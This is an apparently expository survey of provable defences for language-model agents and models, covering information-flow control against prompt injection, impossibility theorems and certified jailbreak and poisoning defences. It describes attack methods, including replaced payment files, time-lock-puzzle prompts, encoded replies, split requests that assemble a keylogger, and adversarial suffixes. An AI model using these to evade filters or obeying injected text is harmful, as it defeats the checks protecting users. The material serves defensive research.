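In Randori, as in CaMeL, a model writes a program for the task before anything reads untrusted data. If the program fails, the model needs the error message to repair it, but that message may depend on untrusted data, which would make the repaired program untrusted too. Randori therefore lets the model test and repair its program on mock data, where every file contains the same placeholder text. The model then writes the final program for the real account.

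These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |

CaMeL's totals are smaller because some of its attacked runs did not finish. On the other two models, the LLMbda agent resisted all 864 attacks.

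Garby and colleagues conclude that their agent gets this security with essentially no loss of utility. The comparison with CaMeL somewhat favors their agent, because they deliberately gave it less strict policies. For example, its rule for scheduling a future payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. The agent's planning model may also endorse untrusted data. Without that permission, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows of the table are wide, at about 56–94% and 11–64%, and they overlap.

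### Attacks stopped by the plan and attacks stopped by the labels

In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, a program that summarizes recent transactions has no step that sends money, so an injected request for a transfer fails. Garby and colleagues credit these defeats to the architecture, in which the system writes the program before reading any untrusted data. In the other 47 combinations, the program contains steps that could serve the attacker as well as the user, and only enforcing the labels can rule the attack out.

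With CaMeL's checks off and only its architecture in place, attacks succeeded in five of 622 runs across two models. The architecture should have stopped two of the five. In those two, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so text in the file could select any of them. Writing the plan first therefore guarantees little when the data can determine which tools the plan calls.

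With its checks on, CaMeL resisted all 588 completed attacks. The difference between five successful attacks and none is small, so these tests give little evidence of how much the labels add. Even a perfect score on the 47 harder combinations is statistically compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, so the proof is much better evidence than the score.

### Tasks lost to the checks

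Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easier to mislead. Excluding scoring errors and outcomes their policies allowed, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without checks. With its checks off, FIDES reduced this to 21 by keeping untrusted text in variables. Turning the checks on reduced it to zero.

"Zero" here means no violations of the stated policies. Costa and colleagues did not count one injection that made the assistant recommend a particular destination, because it changed only the wording of a reply and did not leak data or alter the agent's actions. The reply kept its untrusted label, which an application could show to the user.

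The basic agent also allowed no real injections once its checks were on, so hiding text in variables was not necessary for security. Its benefit is that more tasks survive the checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks, using OpenAI's o1:

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, checks off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
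| Basic agent, checks on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, checks on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES recovers a good part of the loss, except in travel, where the policies already allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted data. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is designed to prevent.

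Newer models have not removed this cost. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, describe ELBA, a system in which a model writes programs in the typed language Haskell. A program's type shows which outside effects it can have, such as writing files or sending messages. ELBA rejects any program whose type does not fit the developer's policy, and an existing Haskell library tracks labels while the program runs. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets agents choose their next step after reading data. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on the 21 Slack tasks:

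| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Across the four models combined, ELBA lost 42% of the tasks it could complete without policies, and CaMeL lost 67%. But ELBA took about three times as long to run.

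The loss is similar for agents that keep data between requests. Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. Their system, SPA, completed 35.3% of these tasks with label checks and 62.5% without them. On the original single-request tasks, the checks reduced the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. They rejected about half of the single-request plans before any tool ran, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

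With checks, the recorded attack success rate was zero on single requests and 0.2% on conversations. Two of the successes recorded in conversations were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected the plans, and they probably account for the whole 0.2%. But even without checks, the rate was at most 0.4% in either test. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of the threat they care most about, text that an agent stores during one request and acts on during another.

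### Attackers who adapt

Current models often resist AgentDojo's prompt injections even without information-flow labels. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, all four models resisted every attack with the policies turned off. But AgentDojo's attack texts do not adapt to the defence. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding attacks, consistently got past the defences of the company's GPT-5.5.

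They therefore ran a second test to simulate an attacker who always misleads the model. Whenever a sub-agent read data containing an injection, they replaced its assigned task with the attacker's text. Each model had 735 attacked runs. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is closer to the theoretical guarantee, because the result no longer depends on whether a model recognises an attack. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks that the agents completed, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

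Defences that rely on a model's judgement have a similar weakness when the threat is a person asking for private information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that hold somebody's sensitive records and talk to outsiders who want them. It covers attacks made through ordinary conversation and excludes prompt injection. One existing defence gives the model a detailed procedure for checking identity and consent. Assistants using it leaked 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks its designers had prepared for. They leaked 43.8–75.6% under three new attacks that Shim and colleagues designed after studying such defences.

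Their own system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and uses a program outside the model's conversation to check every attempt to write or share data. It leaked 0.5–2.3% under the same three attacks and at most 3.3% in any test. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an assistant with another defence and none from an assistant with FlowSeal.

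FlowSeal's leakage is low but not zero, partly because one of its checks relies on a model to judge what text means. Before text goes to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares it with the protected records and decides whether it reveals any of them. The labels determine when FlowSeal must make this check, but the model has to judge whether, for example, a paraphrase gives away a diagnosis. When Shim and colleagues removed the model, blocking all such text reduced utility to zero, and allowing all of it raised leakage under one attack from 0.5% to 24.9%.

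FlowSeal also reduces legitimate sharing. When the owner of the records was willing to consent, FlowSeal's assistant released only 32.7% of the requested items, while assistants with four other defences released 61–86%. This was mainly because FlowSeal's assistant asked for consent less often.

### The replaced file

The two attacks that succeeded against the LLMbda agent used the same combination of user task and injected request. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With GPT-5.2, this attack succeeded in two of three runs. An attacker who knew this would have no reason to try the other combinations, even though the agent resisted 99.8% of attacks overall.

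Labels cannot prevent this attack without also preventing the task. The user wants a plumber's bill for $50 and an electrician's bill for $80 to produce different payments, but noninterference requires the payment to be the same whatever the file contains. No agent can do both, so the planning model endorses the file's contents, overriding their label. That label records where the text came from, which is the same for the genuine bill and the substitute, so any rule based only on labels must treat them alike. When Garby and colleagues disallowed endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer pay the genuine bill either.

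They argue that an agent could stop the attack only by reading the file and judging it suspicious, which labels cannot do. A developer can still reduce the damage. If the company that issued the bill signed it digitally, the label could record the signature, which the substitute would lack. A policy could also limit payments to accounts the user has paid before, or require the user to confirm a new account number. None of these measures would help if the company itself sent a fraudulent bill.

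Two different cases account for the overlap in remaining attacks among four independent systems. Garby and colleagues describe the remaining attacks as the same in all four and read this as a limit of information-flow defences in general, but the agreement is looser than that. LLMbda and CaMeL share the replaced payment file, which CaMeL's developers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, a typed-language system written in Scala, share a case from the travel tasks in which an agent quotes hotel reviews to the user. AgentDojo records this as a successful attack because the quotation contains the attacker's sentence.

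The hotel case partly reflects the scoring, since a user who asks for reviews may want to see them quoted. The systems also share a benchmark and some of their design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. But the conclusion about the payment file follows from the user's request, which requires the file to control the payment, so it holds regardless of how many systems failed.

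### Wrong labels, side channels and habitual approval

A proof about labels assumes that the labels are right. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injection tasks targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a developer has no list of where attacks will come from. They also used an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely.

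The software that tracks the labels can also make errors. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. Their proofs rule out this kind of error in LLMbda.

Side channels are leaks through something other than an output's content, such as its timing or size. Encryption usually hides a message's content but not its length, so an eavesdropper may be able to distinguish a one-word answer from a long explanation. Neither Costa and colleagues nor Shim and colleagues include such leaks in their analysis, but Shim and colleagues' measurements of FlowSeal suggest that enforcement can create a visible signal. During one attack, assistants made an average of 57 model calls per run with FlowSeal and 47 with no defence, mainly because they rewrote and retried messages that FlowSeal had blocked. Someone able to count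 the calls might infer that a message contained protected information, though Shim and colleagues did not test this.

When a system asks the user to approve blocked actions, its guarantee depends on the user's attention. Costa and colleagues worry, like Willison, that users will approve requests out of habit, and warn that attackers can also try to persuade them to approve. Zhou and colleagues add that coding agents often ask people to approve long, opaque commands. Neither paper measures how often users approve something harmful. Label checks can reduce the number of requests, because actions that already satisfy the policy need no approval.

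### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) that FIDES had become part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes FIDES as experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can submit a report. Suppose an injected instruction causes the agent to open a file of passwords and try to publish it in a comment. The agent may open the file, but reading it marks the conversation as private, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public data. FIDES blocks the comment and can ask a person whether to allow it. FIDES would also block an attempt to overwrite a project file, because the tool for writing files does not accept untrusted data.

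FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model by default, as in the research version. Microsoft advises developers to use ordinary tool calls when all data come from one trusted source, or when the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

Some of the drawbacks seen in the tests remain in the product. If a developer lets the main model read an untrusted bug report directly, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the conversation. Approval requests name the blocked tool and the label responsible, but Microsoft concedes that they do not fully explain the decision. The riskiest default is that FIDES treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them, so an injection arriving through that tool would pass the integrity check. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted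 instead.

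## What the impossibility arguments prove, and why these two guarantees escape them

Four lines of argument against worst-case guarantees for AI draw on the theory of computation, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, cryptography and the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Each proves something narrower than the claim that AI cannot have such guarantees. If any of them ruled out every such guarantee, the proofs for DP-SGD and the LLMbda calculus would have to contain a mistake.

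### No program can check every other program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. One such question is whether a program ever prints a forbidden text.

An algorithm that could decide whether any given program ever prints a forbidden text would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A silently and then prints the forbidden text. B is safe exactly when A runs forever, so an algorithm that could always tell whether B is safe could also tell whether A finishes.

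Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to AI in three steps. A general AI can carry out any computation, so analysing it is as hard as analysing an arbitrary program. Its safety depends on what it does, and some programs are safe while others are not. Therefore no algorithm can correctly sort all such systems into safe and unsafe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) had earlier used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is also pessimistic about containment, but points out that this proof works only for arbitrary programs.

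That restriction matters because every checker misjudges some program or never finishes judging it, but the program can differ from one checker to the next. This does not imply that some program is beyond every proof, let alone that all useful programs are. For example, it is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops never prints the forbidden text.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but he gives several reasons why this is not enough. The search may be impossibly long, as it is for chess, which he says has about 10⁴⁴ positions. No algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations at once. A general AI may also rewrite itself, and no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will still hold afterward.

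Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but argue that engineers can still build systems with proved properties. They stress that the theorem concerns checking an arbitrary AI. A designer can instead start from components proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems that all have the property, without a universal checker. They concede that the main difficulty for alignment is defining the function that judges whether an output is acceptable.

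### Differential privacy and noninterference are undecidable too

Differential privacy and noninterference are good tests of this reply, because no algorithm can check every program for them either. Denning and Denning used the halting problem to show this for information flow, and a similar argument covers both properties. Let A be any program and s a secret bit. A new program runs A one step at a time and tosses a fair coin before each step. If the coin lands tails, the new program prints 0 and stops. If A finishes before any toss lands tails, the new program prints s.

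If A never finishes, the new program prints 0 whatever the secret s is. If A finishes after ten steps, the program prints 1 with probability 1/1,024 when s is 1, and never when s is 0. Pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, does not allow that difference for any finite ε. The program therefore satisfies both noninterference and pure differential privacy exactly when A runs forever, so a perfect checker for either property would solve the halting problem.

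*Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (Barthe, Chadha and colleagues, 2019) proves that whether a program is differentially private is undecidable, even for programs that have one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output and finish with probability 1.

Limiting programs to finite data makes the question decidable but still very hard. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi and Nissim, 2019) studies programs that make random choices but have no loops. A checker has to rule out a violation for every pair of neighbouring inputs, and testing one pair means counting how many of the possible random choices lead to each output. The paper shows that approximating a program's ε is also hard in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) shows that loops make the exact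 problem considerably harder.

*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows why noninterference is hard to check. Suppose a program prints "true" exactly when a secret bit is 1 and its other inputs satisfy a long logical formula. The program leaks nothing if and only if no inputs satisfy the formula. Checking such programs is therefore as hard as confirming that a formula has no solution. That problem is coNP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

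*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that verifying the safety of a sufficiently expressive AI is coNP-complete, and presents this as one of five proofs that safe, highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers. Noninterference is equally hard to verify for finite programs, yet people build systems that have it. Yao also argues that safety engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, and that nobody can do this for AI. The proof for DP-SGD requires no such list, because the differential privacy inequality covers every set of outputs.

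Builders avoid the hardness by not checking arbitrary programs. One method, which Denning and Denning used, is to tolerate rejecting some secure programs. For example, setting a public variable to a secret number multiplied by zero is harmless, since the result is always zero, but *Secure Information Flow by Model Checking Pushdown System* (2010) reports that typical information-flow rules reject it because they check only whether a secret was involved. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that every program its rules accept is secure.

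Another method is to restrict the programming language. Barthe and colleagues found that differential privacy becomes decidable if programs cannot assign new values to integer or real-number variables inside a loop. Many standard private algorithms, including randomised response, fit within this limit. For any program that does, their tool either proves differential privacy or produces a counterexample.

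DP-SGD and LLMbda go further because neither needs to test the part that is hard to analyse. Clipping and noise limit each example's effect whatever the neural network computes. LLMbda's interpreter enforces the label rules on every program in the language, so the theorem covers even programs that never finish, although no algorithm can decide in general which programs those are.

Both guarantees can survive some self-modification. If a model trained with differential privacy repeatedly rewrites its own parameters without further access to the private data, every later version is post-processing of the first, so it has the same ε and δ. An LLMbda agent can likewise write and run new code indefinitely, and the theorem applies to all of it. Its guarantee would fail only if the agent could replace the interpreter.

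Gumbau Mezquita's theorem defines a safety property as a set of acceptable input–output functions. Differential privacy does not fit that definition, because it limits how much the training data affect which function the developer ends up with, so its guarantee does not contradict the theorem. But his informal conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, is too broad.

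### Vassilev's theorem and the policy that blocks everything

Vassilev bases his argument on a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The theorem concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one string. Therefore, for all but finitely many strings x, every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

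Yet for large n, nobody can prove of any particular string that no program shorter than n bits outputs it. If somebody could, a program could search through all possible proofs, find one that establishes this for some string x, and output x. The search program consists of a fixed part, say 100,000 bits long, plus the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, so the whole program is about 100,020 bits long. It outputs x, although the proof established that no program under a million bits does. If the proof system never proves anything false, no such proof can exist.

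Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that a policy blocks as unacceptable. This set is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words. It therefore contains prompts for which the statement about program length is true but unprovable. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about program length, whereas evading a policy means that the policy lets a harmful prompt through. Every x in the proof is a prompt that the policy blocks, so none of them evades it.

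Every step of the proof holds for a policy that blocks every prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, many of them have no short program, and no checker can prove that they have none once n is large. Yet no prompt gets past this policy, so the proof does not show that a policy can be bypassed. The same steps hold for a useful policy, such as a help desk that answers a thousand fixed questions and blocks all other text.

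A repaired argument would use an unprovable statement about harm. For any fixed set of rules, there are plausibly some harmful prompts that cannot be proved harmful from those rules. But a cautious policy can still block every harmful prompt by admitting only prompts that are provably harmless. It would also block some harmless prompts, just as the information-flow rules reject multiplication by zero. The repaired argument would therefore show that no policy can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive.

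Vassilev intends his result to cover more than text filters, and his list of guardrails includes cleaning the training data, restricting tools, safety interlocks and approval workflows. He adds in NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* that some prompt can always potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure". Taken literally, this claim covers information-flow control, and the LLMbda theorem is a counterexample to it. For the agent that sends a meeting reminder, no e-mail can change the reminder's subject or wording, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Differential privacy does not depend on a guardrail that a prompt could defeat, because its bound also holds for a jailbroken model.

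The practical advice in the NIST announcement does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Experience with adaptive attacks is a good reason to do all of this, and information-flow control is one way to limit the damage.

### Filters that judge meaning

The case against filters is stronger when they have to decide what a text means. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that allow or block a model's replies based on their content. They first use Rice's theorem to show that no filter can always tell whether a program in a reply is malicious. They acknowledge that this result does not strictly apply in practice, because real inputs and computer memories are finite. Their second result covers replies of limited length.

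Suppose a filter allows some strings and forbids others. A user can ask the model to write its reply in a reversible code that turns a forbidden string into an allowed one. The filter allows the encoded reply, and the user decodes it to read the forbidden content. Since any allowed string might carry forbidden content, a filter that had to block every such string would have to block every reply, unless it forbade nothing to begin with.

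The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter lacks the information to identify which code the user chose. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes when transforming text, but that access to a code interpreter could remove this limitation.

They also describe an attack that works when a filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks for one bit of the forbidden text in each conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 conversations. The attack works only if any filter on prompts lets these requests through.

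Splitting a request can be simpler than encoding the reply. In one of their examples, a user wants a program that secretly records what a victim types. The user asks in separate conversations for an e-mail inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that logs keystrokes to a file, and a function that e-mails a file to a server. Each answer has innocent uses, and the user combines the answers afterwards.

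Encoding or splitting text does not weaken a limit on influence. Under differential privacy, encoding a reply is post-processing, so the same bound applies to the encoded text. Under information-flow control, an encrypted password keeps the password's label, and a text assembled from several pieces gets the join of their labels. A filter that judges meaning would have to recognise every possible encoding, but these two guarantees do not depend on recognising the content.

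Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend moving in this direction by treating the problem as one of computer security. They adapt two access-control models from the 1970s, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for integrity. In their framework, each user, model, tool and file has a security level, and a tool carries out instructions only from sources at its own level or higher. They concede that these rules alone are too restrictive, so they add fixed templates that let approved kinds of message cross between levels.

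Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that filtering prompts can fail as well. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking prompt that encodes the puzzle in its choice of words. Several words would usually fit at each point in a text, and these free choices carry the hidden message.
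3. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and follows the request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a weaker cryptographic assumption is enough to show that no efficient filter, including slower ones, can detect the hidden request.

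Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for replies. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish those replies from the first model's, even a filter that uses more computing time than the model.

These theorems show that certain models exist, so no outside filter can be reliable for every possible model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. The theorems don't settle whether some filter could be reliable for a particular commercial model.

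Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that black-box access (only sending prompts and reading replies) is not enough. This conclusion is reasonable if safety means blocking harmful content, but it is too broad for safety in general. LLMbda's interpreter is outside the model and has only black-box access to it. If an e-mail contains a request hidden in a time-lock puzzle, the model may solve the puzzle and follow the request. Its reply still counts as untrusted because the model has read the e-mail, so a tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

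An information-flow system loses this protection wherever it makes an exception by judging what the data means. For example, the model FlowSeal uses to check outgoing text is the kind of filter these papers criticise, and an encoded diagnosis might get past it.

### Proofs and the physical world

Some researchers want proofs that cover an AI's effects on the world. Melo and colleagues cite Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable general AI. Sceptics object that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody has an accurate enough description of the bodies, minds and societies an AI might affect. Even with such a description, proving something about a real situation would require detailed measurements of the situation's starting conditions.

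For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the Perseverance rover's landing software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but their result did not cover the physical descent or a defective transistor. Similarly, a proof that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a fixed list requires no biology, but it does not cover harmful sequences missing from the list. To prove that the machine can never produce anything harmful, engineers would need a model of how any sequence might affect a human body.

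This argument applies to guarantees about outcomes, such as "nobody will come to harm". Differential privacy and information-flow control avoid it because they guarantee less. Dwork and Naor proved that Dalenius's goal, which depends on what readers already know, is unattainable for useful databases. Differential privacy requires no model of that knowledge. Similarly, proving a property of labels doesn't require predicting what anyone will do with a message.

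But the argument does apply to the assumptions behind the two proofs. Training code may add too little noise, and a developer may forget to label a tool. Someone who uses a model over the internet cannot easily confirm that the provider is running the software the proof describes. Inspections and audits can make such mistakes less likely, but they provide only empirical evidence.

### Are these guarantees about the model?

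Even if both proofs are sound, someone might object that neither is about the AI model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and information-flow control is a property of the software around the model.

The objection is correct about the definition of differential privacy, which applies to a training procedure and not to a single model considered apart from its history. Suppose two companies publish identical parameter files, one produced with DP-SGD and the other by ordinary training that happened to end at the same numbers. Only the first company can offer the guarantee, and nobody could discover this by examining the files.

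The guarantee still limits what the finished model can reveal. Whichever model the training produces, its parameters and replies give only limited evidence about whether a given record was in the data, apart from the rare exceptions that δ allows. This holds for every prompt, although the proof is based on the training procedure.

Information-flow control has no comparable answer to the objection, because its theorem would hold even if an attacker had built the model. The guarantee applies to the agent as a whole, and for many purposes that is what people need. A bank's customer cares whether an injected e-mail can redirect a payment, not whether the model or the surrounding program prevents it. The objection does matter to anyone who uses the model without that program, because the parameters alone do not provide the protection.

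A second objection is that both guarantees hold only because they do not depend on what the model does, so they cannot establish much about its behaviour. The premise is true, and it explains why the proofs still work for very large models that nobody understands. Ordinary computer security works the same way. The proof for the seL4 kernel covers the separation between programs without analysing what each program is for, and people still regard it as a substantial guarantee.

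The second half is partly true. Both methods rule out some behaviour that would otherwise occur, since VaultGemma does not learn facts that appear in only one training sequence, and agents complete fewer tasks once the label checks are on. But both guarantees still allow very bad behaviour. VaultGemma could give dangerous instructions that it had learned from thousands of documents, and an LLMbda agent could lie to its user.

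### The version of the claim that is false

Differentially private language models and LLMbda agents accept any text and still have proved limits on influence. They disprove the claim that nobody can prove anything nontrivial about a useful, open-ended AI system for every input and every attacker.

The impossibility claim is easier to defend when it is restricted to the model itself: nobody can always determine whether an arbitrary finished model is safe by examining only its parameters or its replies. Neither differential privacy nor information-flow control refutes this narrower claim. Rice's theorem supports it for systems that can carry out any computation, and the complexity results suggest that finite systems will often be too hard to check.

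The claim still holds for filters that must separate harmful from harmless text, provided the model can encode its replies or has more computing time than the filter. It also holds for physical and social outcomes, as long as nobody can model them accurately.

The four arguments leave open whether a particular model could have a guarantee about the meaning of its outputs. Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, and the cryptographic results concern specially constructed models. A developer might still design a model together with a proof that it never produces a certain kind of harmful reply, but would first need a precise definition of that harm.

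## Limiting the effect of changed inputs: altered prompts, poisoned data and deletion requests

The inequality that defines differential privacy compares two runs of a program on inputs that differ in one record. The record can be something other than a person's data, and the program can be something other than a training procedure. The inequality can limit what an attacker gains by altering a pixel, if each pixel of a photograph counts as a record, or by planting a page of training text, if each page does. Such guarantees require specifying exactly which input may change and by how much, which is easier than defining harm.

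### Altered images

An image classifier gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the highest-scoring label. Attackers can often change the reported label with alterations to the image too small for a person to notice. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated the numbers that make up an image as the records of a database. They added random noise early in the network, scaled to the largest alteration they wanted to withstand, so that the scores became (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to any alteration up to that size. The later layers only post-process the noisy values, so the guarantee holds whatever those layers compute.

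Let p_A be the winning label's score, averaged over the noise, and p_B the runner-up's. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages obey the same inequality as probabilities. After an attack, the new averages p_A′ and p_B′ therefore satisfy

p_A′ ≥ (p_A − δ) / e^ε and p_B′ ≤ e^ε · p_B + δ.

Label A is certain to stay ahead if its lowest possible score exceeds B's highest. Multiplying both sides by e^ε turns this into

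p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0, p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.25, the right-hand side is about 0.68, so the condition holds. No permitted attack can push A's score below 0.45 or B's above 0.41. If the permitted alterations are twice as large, group privacy doubles ε to 1 and the right-hand side rises to 1.85. No score can be that high, so the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

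In this approach, called randomised smoothing, a model averages its predictions over noisy versions of the input. The averages are estimated from repeated runs, typically a few hundred per image, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. The largest network that Lecuyer and colleagues tested was Google's Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Adding noise lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 69%, but they could certify correct predictions on 60% of test images against attacks of size 0.1. Such an attack can change one colour value by a tenth of its range, or all 268,000 values in the image by about 0.02% of the range each.

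### Text added to a prompt

This kind of noise does not carry over directly to language models, because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead proposes deleting random parts of the user's query while leaving the application's own instructions intact. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in a prompt and combines the resulting replies. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that assumption rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. The paper assumes only that an attack fails with at least a certain probability once k or more characters have changed. Both versions rely on assumptions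 about the attack, so the guarantee might not cover a jailbreak that does not depend on exact spelling.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method for protecting a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. The method assumes only a limit on how much text the attacker adds. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful prompt to mislead the filter. The program checks the prompt as it arrived, then deletes 20 tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each deletion. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

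The guaranteed detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate. On harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, that rate was 92% with Meta's Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. Checking many versions of each prompt makes false alarms more likely, but the filters still passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

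The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, a suffix requires 21 checks, while a single block inserted anywhere requires about 1,800. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, there are more than 10²⁰ versions to check, so the full guarantee is impractical to compute.

The certificate gives no protection against harmful prompts that the filter misses in their original form. Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful prompts tested. The detection rates are also averages over one collection of prompts. An attacker can write a different harmful prompt that the filter misses, or put the request into code, without adding a suffix. Kumar and colleagues prove a relational property, that limited additions cannot turn a "harmful" verdict into a "safe" one. They could only measure whether the filter's original verdict is right, which is a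 meaning property.

The same limit applies to smoothing methods that rely on a model to classify replies as harmful. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general theoretical analysis of such defences and a version that needs only prompts and replies, so it works with closed commercial models.

### Poisoned training data

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to plant text in a model's training data, but differential privacy limits the effect of each planted record. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) calculated that limit for an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the training algorithm, but not the random noise.

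Let the attacker's cost measure how far the trained model falls short of what the attacker wants, with zero meaning complete success. Write J(D) for the average cost after training on clean data D, and J(D̃) for the average after the attacker has changed k records. For any number a, "the cost exceeds a" describes a set of possible models, so changing one record can reduce its probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The average cost is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all values of a from zero upwards. It therefore also falls by a factor of at most e^ε, and repeating the step for each changed record gives

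J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The cost function can measure anything, including someone's judgement of how harmful the model is, because the bound only compares training on poisoned data with training on clean data. The bound does not show that the clean model is harmless.

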